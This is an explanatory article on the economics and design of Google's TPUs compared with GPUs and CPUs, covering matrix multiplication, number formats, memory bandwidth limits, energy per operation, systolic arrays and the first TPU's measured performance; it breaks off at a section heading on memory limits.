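# Tensor processing units and GPUs: the economics of specialised hardware for deep learning

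## What are TPUs, GPUs and tensor cores, and what work do they do?

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs to run neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is an older and broader kind of chip. It started out drawing images for video games, and researchers later found that the same hardware suits neural networks. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs for data centres, has since 2017 also built tensor cores into them: small units that multiply matrices, meaning rectangular grids of numbers. (Google muddies the terms by using "TensorCore" for an entire processor core of a TPU.)

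TPUs and GPUs are both accelerators, chips that take over one class of computation from a computer's main processor. They are alternatives for the same work, most of which is matrix multiplication. The benefits of specialising a chip for matrix multiplication, and what its owner gives up in return, depend on how the multiplication uses arithmetic and memory.

### A layer is a matrix multiplication

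A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, illustrate this with a layer of three inputs and two neurons. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the first neuron has weights 4, −1 and 2, and the second has weights 1, 3 and −2. Then:

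First neuron: (2 × 4) + (1 × −1) + (3 × 2) = 13

Second neuron: (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) + (3 × −2) = −1

After ReLU, the layer outputs 13 and 0. If the weights are arranged in a grid with one column per neuron, the pair before ReLU, (13, −1), is the matrix product of the input row and that grid. The calculation takes six multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum.

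A second example, with inputs 0, 2 and 1, gives outputs of 0 and 4 with the same weights. The inputs and outputs now each form a grid of two rows. The number of multiply-accumulates doubles to 12, but there are still only six weights to fetch. Engineers call a group of examples processed together a batch.

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general rule that multiplying a grid of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates. Each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition, so the number of operations is twice that. A modest layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 4.2 million multiply-accumulates per example, or 2.1 billion for a batch of 512. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, also reduce to matrix multiplication.

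Networks do this arithmetic in two phases, training and inference. Training finds the weights by showing the network examples and adjusting it to reduce its errors. Inference uses the finished network. A fully connected layer like the one above needs one matrix multiplication for inference. According to NVIDIA, it needs three in training: one to compute the output, one to work out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and one to work out how it depends on the weights. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per example, over a very large number of examples. During inference, a person is often waiting for the answer, so the operator cannot hold requests back for long to collect a large batch.

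### CPUs, GPUs and ASICs

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run almost any program. It repeatedly reads values from small stores called registers, performs one operation on them and writes the result back, which is slow for large matrices. Many CPUs also have vector instructions, which apply the same operation to a whole row of numbers at once, and a GPU does this on a much larger scale. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the A100, a GPU with 108 processors on one chip, each with its own instruction schedulers. Inside these processors, tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices, for example 4 by 4, and ordinary arithmetic units handle operations that can't be expressed as matrix products.

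A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for a narrow set of tasks. Leaving out general-purpose machinery saves energy and chip area. The first TPU had a matrix unit of 256 × 256 cells, so it could do 65,536 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. Sato and Young compare the progression to printing a document by character, by line and by page.

The difference between GPUs and TPUs is one of degree, and depends on how much of the chip is used for matrix multiplication. A GPU with tensor cores is partly a matrix processor. Even the first TPU could run many kinds of neural network, using about a dozen instructions and separate hardware for functions such as ReLU, though it still needed a CPU to send it work.

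### Number formats

The number of bits in each weight determines how much memory a network fills and how large a multiplier circuit has to be. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some bits for an exponent, which sets the range, and some for a fraction, which sets the precision. The traditional 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the layouts of two common 16-bit formats: FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and BF16 ("brain float") has 8 and 7. BF16 therefore covers almost the whole range of FP32, up to about 3 × 10³⁸, but with only two or three significant digits. FP16 is more precise, but its largest value is 65,504.

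Google's engineers decided that range mattered more than precision. According to *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk by the TPU project's technical lead (Jouppi, 2025), the company's software was already saving space by keeping only the top 16 bits of each FP32 number. The second TPU built this format, BF16, into its hardware. It multiplied BF16 inputs and added up the products in FP32, which gave the same results as the existing software with smaller multipliers.

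Inference can often use even lower precision. Quantization replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, usually of 8 bits, by dividing the range between a preset minimum and maximum into 256 levels. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, which is precise enough for many networks. Sato and Young report that quantization shrank an image-recognition network called Inception from 91 to 23 megabytes. More recent accelerators also support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, although 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. A network of 200 billion weights needs 800 gigabytes of storage at 32 bits per weight, 400 at 16 bits, 200 at 8 and 100 at 4. Lower precision can make a network less accurate, so engineers have to check the accuracy of each one.

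### Memory, and the limit it sets

A model's weights can be kept in three main kinds of memory. On-chip memory, which shares the silicon with the arithmetic units, is very fast but very small. Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, has 128 megabytes of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, and Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of it. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the bandwidth of a TPU's on-chip memory (the bytes it can deliver per second) at around 22 times that of HBM. Ordinary DRAM, the main memory of most computers, is cheaper and slower than HBM. Data in the host computer's DRAM must also cross a connector to reach the TPU. In the fourth TPU generation, that connector carries 16 gigabytes a second each way, compared with 1,200 for the chip's own HBM.

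The first TPU stored its weights in ordinary DRAM on its own card and read them at 34 gigabytes a second. That bandwidth turned out to be its bottleneck, so Google switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the next generation, which raised the rate to 700 gigabytes a second.

Whether memory or arithmetic holds a program back depends on its operational intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. (The term "arithmetic intensity" means the same.) The roofline formula, as OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives it, then sets a ceiling on speed:

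**attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)**

The name comes from the shape of the graph, where the ceiling rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak rate, then stays flat.

The layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs can run in 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's V100, the first GPU with tensor cores. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers about 900 gigabytes a second, so the slope meets the flat part at 139 operations per byte.

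With a batch of 512, the layer performs 4.3 billion operations and moves 13.6 megabytes, counting inputs, weights and outputs once each. That is 315 operations per byte. At 900 billion bytes a second, memory could supply data for about 284 trillion operations a second, but the chip can perform at most 125 trillion, so the layer takes at least 34 microseconds.

With a batch of one, the layer needs only 8.4 million operations, but all the weights, which alone fill 8.4 megabytes, still have to come from memory. The intensity falls to about 1, which lowers the ceiling to 0.9 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of peak. The layer then takes about 9 microseconds. On these figures, a batch of 512 takes less than four times as long as a batch of one.

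This is why the reuse of weights in the small example matters. For 16-bit numbers, the intensity of a matrix multiplication roughly equals the batch size, as long as the batch is small compared with the layer's other dimensions. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates that a TPU v5e, an inference chip of 2023, reaches its peak at about 240 operations per byte and Nvidia's H100 GPU at about 298. Dividing Ironwood's 16-bit peak by its bandwidth gives 316. These figures are similar for the TPUs and the GPU, so a more specialised matrix unit does not by itself relieve a shortage of bandwidth.

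Memory speed limits language models most, because they write their answers in small pieces and the chips must read all the weights again for each piece. How To Scale Your Model calculates that reading 200 billion 16-bit weights across 32 fourth-generation TPUs takes about 10 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users at once, known as batching, lets the chips use each reading of the weights for many answers. Batching doesn't help with functions such as ReLU, because they perform only one operation on each number before writing it back to memory.

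Measurements from the first TPU show how well the formula predicts the speed of real programs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports both intensities and measured rates for six of Google's production networks. Its intensities count multiply-accumulates per byte of weights, and each multiply-accumulate is two operations. One network of fully connected layers performed 200 multiply-accumulates per byte. At 34 gigabytes a second, that limits it to 13.6 trillion operations a second, and it reached 12.3 trillion. A convolutional network with an intensity of 2,888 was limited instead by the chip's peak of 92 trillion, and reached 86 trillion.

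A second convolutional network did much worse, reaching 14.1 trillion operations per second, although its intensity of 1,750 should also have put it on the flat part of the roof. Some of its layers were too shallow to fill the matrix unit. Four others were fully connected, with an intensity of only 32, and the chip spent about 35% of its cycles waiting for weights. The formula gives only an upper bound, and a network's average intensity can hide the layers that slow it down.

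### What a chip costs over its life

Speed is only half of the comparison. Companies that buy accelerators by the thousand look at total cost of ownership:

**total cost of ownership = purchase price + years of service × yearly running cost**

Running cost covers electricity, cooling, space and upkeep. Legendre and Fagervik's slides on the Google paper *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, which share its title, list as one of the lessons using purchase price plus running cost instead of purchase price alone. In an invented example, a chip that costs $10,000 to buy and $2,000 a year to run costs $20,000 over five years. A chip that costs $12,000 to buy and $1,000 a year to run costs $17,000, so it is the better buy if the two are equally fast.

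Outsiders rarely have the figures to complete the formula for a TPU. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues declined to publish what Google paid for its chips. They used performance per watt as a stand-in because power correlates with total cost. By 2026, Jouppi and colleagues treated performance per watt as a goal in itself and ranked it above performance per dollar of ownership, because new data centres struggle to secure enough electricity.

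### How Google came to build its own chip

Google had discussed putting GPUs or custom chips into its data centres as early as 2006, but according to the 2017 paper, the few programs that could have used them already ran practically for free on spare capacity, so there was little to gain. That changed in 2013, when engineers projected that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. Google's conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher estimate of two to three times the whole fleet if CPUs did all the work, but either figure was enough to justify a chip.

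Google wanted the first TPU to have ten times the cost-performance of GPUs at inference, and it bought GPUs for training. Jouppi dates the start of the project to late 2013, while the slides give 2014. The first TPU was in service in 2015, 15 months after the project began. While it was still being manufactured, the team concluded that training had become the limiting factor in producing new models (Gartenberg, 2024, *TPU transformation*), so they built the second TPU for training.

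Google has since alternated between chips for one phase and chips for both. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts eight generations, the latest with four separate systems. The table gives the year these four were announced, because Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed them all as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026.

| Generation | Year | Main purpose |
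|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Training |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Training (a separate "lite" version did inference) |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | Inference |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | Training |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | Mainly inference; Google Cloud also offers it for training |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | Training and inference |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | Large-scale training |
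| TPU 8i | 2026 | Inference and reinforcement learning |
| TPU 8tx | 2026 | Inference on confidential data, small-scale training |
| TPU 8i Max | 2026 | Inference with very long inputs |

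## Why does matrix-only hardware use less energy and chip area?

When a conventional processor multiplies two numbers, it spends most of the energy on handling the instruction and moving the numbers, not on the multiplication itself. A chip for matrix multiplication can reduce this energy use because it repeats one simple step in an order that engineers know in advance. One instruction can cover many calculations, each number read from memory can be used many times, and the numbers can have fewer bits.

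Engineers measure the energy of an operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draws one watt. The first TPU could perform 92 trillion a second, so every extra picojoule per operation would have added 92 watts at full speed.

### Instruction overhead

*Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's parallel computing course CS149, lists the steps a modern processor takes to execute one instruction. The processor reads the instruction, decodes it, checks whether it depends on unfinished work, finds a free arithmetic unit, reads the operands (the input numbers) from registers and moves them to that unit. It then does the arithmetic and writes the result back to a register. Most of this work is much the same whether the instruction performs one multiplication or a hundred.

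In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands takes about 30 pJ. The table compares that with the energy used for arithmetic in four GPU instructions.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four-element dot product, 16-bit | 6 | 30 | 83% |
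| Tensor-core instruction, 16-bit | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| Tensor-core instruction, 8-bit integers | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Dally's slide gives the overhead as 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but the first two percentages are relative to the arithmetic alone and the last two to the total. The table gives every overhead as a percentage of the total.

The dot product multiplies two lists of four numbers pairwise and adds the products, which takes four multiply-adds. The 16-bit tensor-core instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64. Including overhead, the energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 pJ for a single multiply-add instruction to 9 pJ for the dot product and about 2.2 pJ for the tensor-core instruction. The arithmetic itself uses slightly more energy, rising from 1.5 to 1.7 pJ per multiply-add, so the whole saving comes from dividing each instruction's 30 pJ overhead among more multiply-adds.

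These energies are for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which is much older than any GPU with tensor cores, so the proportions are more useful than the absolute values. They also come from a company with an interest in showing that its tensor cores waste little energy.

CPUs are far less energy-efficient. Dally gives 250 pJ per instruction for a CPU core made at 28 nanometres, of which a 16-bit integer addition needs 0.032 pJ and the other 99.99% is overhead. *Domain-Specific Architectures*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Architecture* (2019), argues that minor changes to existing processor cores might gain 10%, but that order-of-magnitude gains require hundreds of arithmetic operations per instruction instead of one.

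The first TPU performed far more than hundreds of operations per instruction. Its 12-byte matrix instruction multiplies a whole batch of inputs by a 256 × 256 grid of weights, which takes 13 million multiply-accumulates for a batch of 200. Even if the instruction's overhead were a thousand times Dally's 30 pJ, it would come to only about 0.002 pJ per multiply-accumulate. In later TPUs, according to How To Scale Your Model, a single control core still directs 2,048 general arithmetic units and four matrix units. Most of the possible saving comes from the first increases in work per instruction, though. On Dally's figures, removing the remaining overhead from a 16-bit tensor-core instruction would save only about another fifth of the energy.

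### Narrow numbers

A circuit that multiplies two binary numbers works much like long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 pairs of digits and two 32-bit numbers give 1,024, so quadrupling the width means about 16 times as much work. The work for integer addition grows only in proportion to the width. Floating-point addition takes more energy and chip area than integer addition because the circuit has to line up the two exponents before it can add, then adjust and round the result.

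The standard energy figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz of Stanford and are for a 45-nanometre process. Dally presents them alongside area figures from a separate 45-nanometre design exercise. Google's *Ten Lessons* paper on the TPUv4i updated the energy figures for a 7-nanometre process, the generation Google used for its fourth TPU.

| Operation | Energy at 45 nm (pJ) | Area at 45 nm (µm²) | Energy at 7 nm (pJ) |
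|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 | 0.16 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 | 0.38 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 | 0.07 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 | 1.48 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 | 0.34 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 | 1.31 |

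The first TPU multiplied 8-bit integers and added the products into 32-bit sums. On a 45-nanometre process, each multiply-and-add uses 0.3 pJ of energy and 419 square micrometres of chip area, compared with 4.6 pJ and 11,884 square micrometres in 32-bit floating point. The integer operation therefore uses about a fifteenth of the energy and a twenty-eighth of the area. The energy advantage remains with newer manufacturing, at a ratio of about 17 at 7 nanometres.

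Area matters as much as energy. At 45 nanometres, the arithmetic circuits for 65,536 of the narrow cells would occupy about 27 square millimetres. Those for the same number of 32-bit floating-point cells would occupy 779 square millimetres, more than the entire 662-square-millimetre Intel server processor that Google was using at the time.

BF16, the format Google chose for training, also takes less energy to multiply than FP16 because its fractions are shorter. Counting the implied leading 1, the multiplier handles two 8-bit fractions for BF16 and two 11-bit fractions for FP16. In Google's 7-nanometre figures, a BF16 multiplication takes 0.21 pJ, against 0.34 pJ for FP16. Wider numbers also slow down the first TPU. Its matrix unit runs at half speed if either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits instead of 8, and at a quarter of full speed if both do.

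GPUs have adopted narrow numbers too. The peak inference speed of Nvidia's chips rose roughly thousandfold over ten years, and Dally attributes about a 16-fold gain to narrower numbers, about 12.5-fold to more complex instructions, and only about 2.5-fold to better manufacturing. A matrix-only chip can save more area by leaving out wide formats altogether, which CPUs and GPUs can't do because they have to support 64-bit arithmetic for other customers.

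### Reusing data

Fetching a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. According to Dally, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 pJ from a memory of a few kilobytes next to the arithmetic units, 50 pJ from a memory of several megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 pJ from external DRAM. A 32-bit word holds four 8-bit numbers, so reading each one takes 1.25, 12.5 or 160 pJ. The multiply-accumulate itself takes 0.3 pJ. If a chip fetches an 8-bit weight from DRAM and uses it once, the fetch takes more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

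A simple formula combines the three sources of saving:

**energy per multiply-accumulate = arithmetic energy + (instruction overhead ÷ multiply-accumulates per instruction) + (energy per fetch ÷ uses per fetch)**

Narrow numbers reduce the energy used for arithmetic, and also for moving data, since there are fewer bits to move. Instructions that each perform many operations reduce the energy spent on handling instructions. Moving data also takes less energy if the chip uses each number many times before fetching another.

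Reusing data has become more valuable over time. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a study of how much ordinary chip technology can still improve, puts a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 pJ and DRAM access at about 5 pJ per bit. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore uses as much energy as about 530 operations, compared with 290 multiplications on the 45-nanometre figures. Sending a 16-bit number from one side of the chip to the other, at 0.6 pJ per bit, uses as much energy as 64 operations.

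### A systolic array, tick by tick

The TPU's matrix unit reuses data through a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate cells that pass data directly to their neighbours in step with a clock. The idea dates from the 1970s, but according to Jouppi, mainstream computer designers had largely forgotten it.

The small layer from the start can serve as an example, with a third neuron added to make the grid square. Each column holds one neuron's weights, and each row holds the weights for one input.

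| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for first input | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight for second input | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight for third input | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The weights are already loaded and stay in their cells while the array processes three examples: (2, 1, 3), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The first number of each example enters the top row from the left, the second enters the middle row and the third enters the bottom row. On each tick, inputs move one cell to the right and running sums move one cell down. Each row starts one tick after the row above it, so that every input meets the right sum.

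At tick 1, the first example's 2 enters the top-left cell, which computes 2 × 4 = 8.

At tick 2, the 8 moves down and meets the example's second input, 1. The cell there adds 1 × −1 and gets 7. The 2 moves right to the second neuron's column, where the cell computes 2 × 1 = 2. The second example's 0 enters the top-left cell, which the 2 has just left.

At tick 3, the 7 reaches the bottom row and meets the third input, 3. The cell there adds 3 × 2 to the 7 and gets 13, which is the first finished result and matches the earlier calculation by hand.

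The next table shows the running sum in every cell at each tick, from left to right, with a dot for an idle cell. The sums in the bottom row are finished.

| Tick | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Busy cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, ·, · | ·, ·, · | ·, ·, · | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 2, · | 7, ·, · | ·, ·, · | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 0, −2 | −2, 5, · | **13**, ·, · | 6 |
| 4 | ·, 1, 0 | 4, 6, 0 | **0**, **−1**, · | 7 |
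| 5 | ·, ·, −1 | ·, 1, 4 | **8**, **4**, **3** | 6 |
| 6 | ·, ·, · | ·, ·, −1 | ·, **−3**, **5** | 3 |
| 7 | ·, ·, · | ·, ·, · | ·, ·, **1** | 1 |

The first example's results, 13, −1 and 3, come out of successive columns at ticks 3, 4 and 5. The array performs 27 multiply-accumulates with 18 reads, nine for inputs and nine for weights. Fetching both operands separately for each multiply-accumulate would take 54 reads. The array also never writes the intermediate sums to memory.

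The array spends much of these seven ticks filling and emptying, so its cells are busy only 43% of the time. Starting the next matrix before the previous one has finished keeps more of them busy. The University of Illinois slides *Google TPU* show a 3 × 3 array processing several matrices in a row. At tick 6 all nine cells are busy, six with the second matrix and three with the end of the first.

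In the first TPU's 256 × 256 array, the chip read each input once and used it 256 times, once in each column. Each sum accumulated 256 products as it moved down a column. The chip used each weight once for every example in the batch.

Dally's figures suggest that if each cell fetched its own 8-bit input from the large on-chip memory, at 12.5 pJ per read and 700 million clock cycles a second, those reads alone would draw about 570 watts. With one read per 256 uses, they draw about 2 watts, compared with 14 for the arithmetic. The TPU was made at 28 nanometres, so the real numbers would be lower, but Jouppi and colleagues measured only 40 watts for the whole chip under load, so it could not have worked without the reuse. Jouppi reports that the array reuses data more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per calculation more than tenfold.

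The wiring also uses less energy and chip area. Each cell connects only to the cells beside it, so designers can lay identical cells edge to edge, without long wires to a shared set of registers.

### What the chip leaves out

Ordinary programs are hard to predict. The next instruction may depend on a result that the processor has not computed yet, and the data could be almost anywhere in memory. CPU designers have therefore added a lot of hardware to predict what a program will do or to keep the processor busy while it waits. Caches keep copies of recently used data nearby in case the program needs them again. Branch prediction predicts which path the program will take and starts work on it early, and out-of-order execution runs later instructions while earlier ones wait. GPUs rely more on multithreading, which keeps thousands of threads ready and switches to another when one has to wait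 for data.

Matrix multiplication needs little of this hardware. The sizes of the matrices determine which numbers the chip will need and when, so software can plan the transfers in advance. The first TPU had no caches, branch prediction, out-of-order execution or multithreading. Instead of a cache, it had on-chip memory that software controlled directly. According to *Computer Architecture*, one common type of cache uses 2.5 times as much energy as an equivalent software-controlled memory.

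With these features omitted, control logic took up only 2% of the chip's area, compared with 24% for the matrix unit and 29% for the memory for intermediate results. The TPU had 25 times as many multiply-accumulate units as the K80, the Nvidia GPU in Google's data centres at the time, on a considerably smaller chip. The missing control logic was not the only reason. The K80's units worked in 32-bit floating point, which takes 28 times the area of the TPU's arithmetic, and this could account for most of the gap.

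The omissions also make the chip's timing predictable. A matrix instruction with a batch of 200 takes 200 clock cycles once its data are in place, and the chip has no cache, so timing doesn't depend on whether the right data are cached. Jouppi and colleagues built a simple performance model of the chip whose predictions differed from the measured number of clock cycles by 8% on average.

Predictable timing matters when people are waiting for answers. The developers of one Google application required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds. Techniques that make a processor faster on average but sometimes fail don't help much with such a limit. To meet it, the CPU and the GPU had to use batches of 16, which held them to 42% and 37% of their highest throughput, respectively. The TPU could use batches of 200 and reached 80%. Part of that difference comes from speed, since a faster chip gets through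 a larger batch in the same time, and the measurements don't separate this effect from that of predictability. A predictable chip also doesn't make the whole service predictable, because the host CPU still does part of the work.

A later comparison tests the energy argument on two chips of the same manufacturing generation, Google's fourth-generation TPU and Nvidia's A100. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on its chip, reports the average power of 64-chip systems running MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks. On the language model BERT, the A100 drew 380 watts per chip and the TPU drew 197. On the image model ResNet, the A100 drew 273 watts and the TPU drew 206.

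The paper offers several explanations. The TPU's 128 × 128 arrays use each input 128 times, while the A100's 4 × 4 units use it only four times and so have to read on-chip memory more often. The A100 also needs about 100 times as much register storage (27 megabytes against 0.25) to keep its many threads ready, and it is a larger chip with longer wires. The TPU has four times as much other on-chip memory, which makes its DRAM transfers more efficient. Google's engineers could not say how much each factor contributed, so the measurements are consistent with a benefit from reusing inputs but don't isolate it.

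The gap is also much smaller than one might expect from the 256-fold reuse or the 99.99% overhead, because the A100 already has tensor cores and narrow formats. Stanford CS149 gives a similar rule of thumb, that a GPU does about 10 times as much work per watt as a CPU running good code, and an accelerator like the TPU about 20 times as much. Fixed-function chips, such as video encoders, can do 100 to 1,000 times as much but can't be reprogrammed.

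### When the array saves nothing

A systolic array reduces reads from on-chip memory, but not the number of times the weights must be read from DRAM, which depends on the batch size and on whether the weights fit on the chip. Reading an 8-bit weight from DRAM takes 160 pJ. Spread over a batch of 200, that is 0.8 pJ per multiply-accumulate, still more than twice the energy of the arithmetic.

Slow memory also leaves the cells idle. Across Google's six production networks, the first TPU's matrix unit was active in only 28% of clock cycles on average. It spent 43% waiting for weights to arrive from memory and another 12% moving them into the array. Moving in a full grid of weights takes 256 cycles. The chip can load the next grid while it works on the current one, but a batch of fewer than 256 input rows finishes before the new weights are in place.

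When running a convolutional network at 10% load, the first TPU still drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 56% for the CPU and 66% for the GPU. The TPU's short development schedule had left no time for many energy-saving features.

How much of the array does useful work also depends on the shape of the matrices. The 3 × 3 example would occupy nine of the first TPU's 65,536 cells. Google's software pads small matrices to fill the array, and the cells taken up by padding do no useful work. How To Scale Your Model advises programmers to keep matrix dimensions larger than the array's side multiplied by the number of matrix units, which comes to 512 for a chip with four units of 128 × 128. When Google's engineers modelled a larger, 512 × 512 version of the first TPU, it was slightly slower than the original, partly because matrices such as 600 × 600 fit it badly.

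Current language models have the same problem. They relate each word to the others through a mechanism called attention, which they divide among parallel "heads" that work with fairly narrow matrices. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates in its glossary entry *Matrix Multiply Unit* that on the 256-wide arrays of Trillium and Ironwood, heads 128 numbers wide can use at most 50% of the array during attention, and heads 64 wide at most 25%. Nvidia's H100 loses almost no capacity on the same shapes because its tensor cores work on smaller blocks.

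## How much better was the first TPU than the chips of its day?

In Google's own tests, the first TPU ran neural networks about 13 to 15 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU from the same data centres. The figures come from a 2017 study by Jouppi and colleagues, which covers inference only and compares chips that Google was using in 2015. In recent tests by SemiAnalysis, however, TPUs mostly did not outperform Nvidia's current GPUs in raw inference speed, but they cost less to own.

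### Six networks on three chips

Google measured six of its production networks, which made up 95% of the work on its TPUs in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers and accounted for 61% of the work. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as sentences by carrying information from one step to the next, and these accounted for 29%. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which accounted for 5%. The six included RankBrain (used in Google's web search), part of Google's translation system, and AlphaGo (which beat a human champion at Go).

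The other two chips were Intel's 18-core Haswell server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. A K80 card carries two GPU chips, and Google's results are for one of them.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU (one chip) | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process (nm) | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 662 | 561 | under 331 |
| Peak rate, 8-bit integers (trillion operations/s) | 2.6 | – | 92 |
| Peak rate, floating point (trillion operations/s) | 1.3 | 2.8 | – |
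| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 51 | 8 | 28 |
| Rated power (W) | 145 | 150 | 75 |
| Chips per server | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Rated power of server (W) | 504 | 1,838 | 861 |

Rated power is what the power supply and cooling must be able to handle. The TPU had 33 times the K80's peak computing rate but about a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

### Speed

The next table shows how fast each network ran per chip, including the time that the accelerators spent waiting for their host server.

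| Network | K80 relative to CPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Weighted mean | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The geometric mean counts all six networks equally, while the weighted mean reflects Google's mix of work. The two averages are close, but results for individual networks varied widely. The TPU was no faster than the K80 on LSTM1 but 60 times as fast on MLP1, partly because the K80 ran MLP1 at only a third of the CPU's speed.

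The K80 did badly partly because limits on response time kept it to small batches. The next table shows the effect on MLP0, whose limit was 7 milliseconds.

| Chip | Batch size | 99% of responses within (ms) | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 7.2 | 5,482 |
| CPU | 64 | 21.3 | 13,194 |
| K80 | 16 | 6.7 | 13,461 |
| K80 | 64 | 8.3 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 | 225,000 |
| TPU | 250 | 10.0 | 280,000 |

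With a batch of 64, the K80 missed the limit by only 1.3 milliseconds and produced 2.7 times as many results. If the developers had accepted 10 milliseconds, the TPU's lead on this network would have fallen from 16.7 times to 7.7. Such limits could also change. The developers of LSTM1 asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014, then tightened the limit to 7 when they moved their network to the TPU.

Microsoft's Catapult system, in use at the time, relied on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It ran CNNs 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core, dual-socket server. One TPU ran two of Google's CNNs 40 and 71 times as fast as one Haswell chip. The comparison is rough because the networks and servers were different, but the gap is large. Google had started its own project with FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time.

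### Performance per watt

Because Google kept its chip prices confidential, Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt in place of cost-performance, and compared whole servers:

**performance per watt = chips per server × speed per chip ÷ power of the server**

With the weighted speeds, work per watt is 4 × 29.2 ÷ 861, or 0.136, for a server with four TPUs and 8 × 1.9 ÷ 1,838, or 0.0083, for a server with eight K80 chips. The TPU server therefore does about 16 times as much work per watt. Subtracting the host's 504 watts from each server leaves 357 watts for the four TPUs and 1,334 for the eight K80 chips, which raises the ratio to 29.

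| | K80 relative to CPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including the host server | 1.2–2.1 | 17–34 | 14–16 |
| Excluding the host server | 1.7–2.9 | 41–83 | 25–29 |

The lower end of each range uses the geometric mean and the upper end uses the weighted mean. Google justified the project with the figures that exclude the host. Those figures make sense for a company adding cards to servers it already owns, but a TPU can't run without a host, so the figures that include the host are better for anyone buying complete machines.

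These calculations use rated power. When busy, the TPU server drew 384 watts and the K80 server drew 991. Using those figures would raise the weighted advantage, including the host, from 16 times to about 20.

A chip's power consumption is a reasonable guide to the cost of electricity and cooling, but not to Nvidia's profit margin or what Google spent on designing the TPU. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the chip met its target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs.

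### How memory held the TPU back

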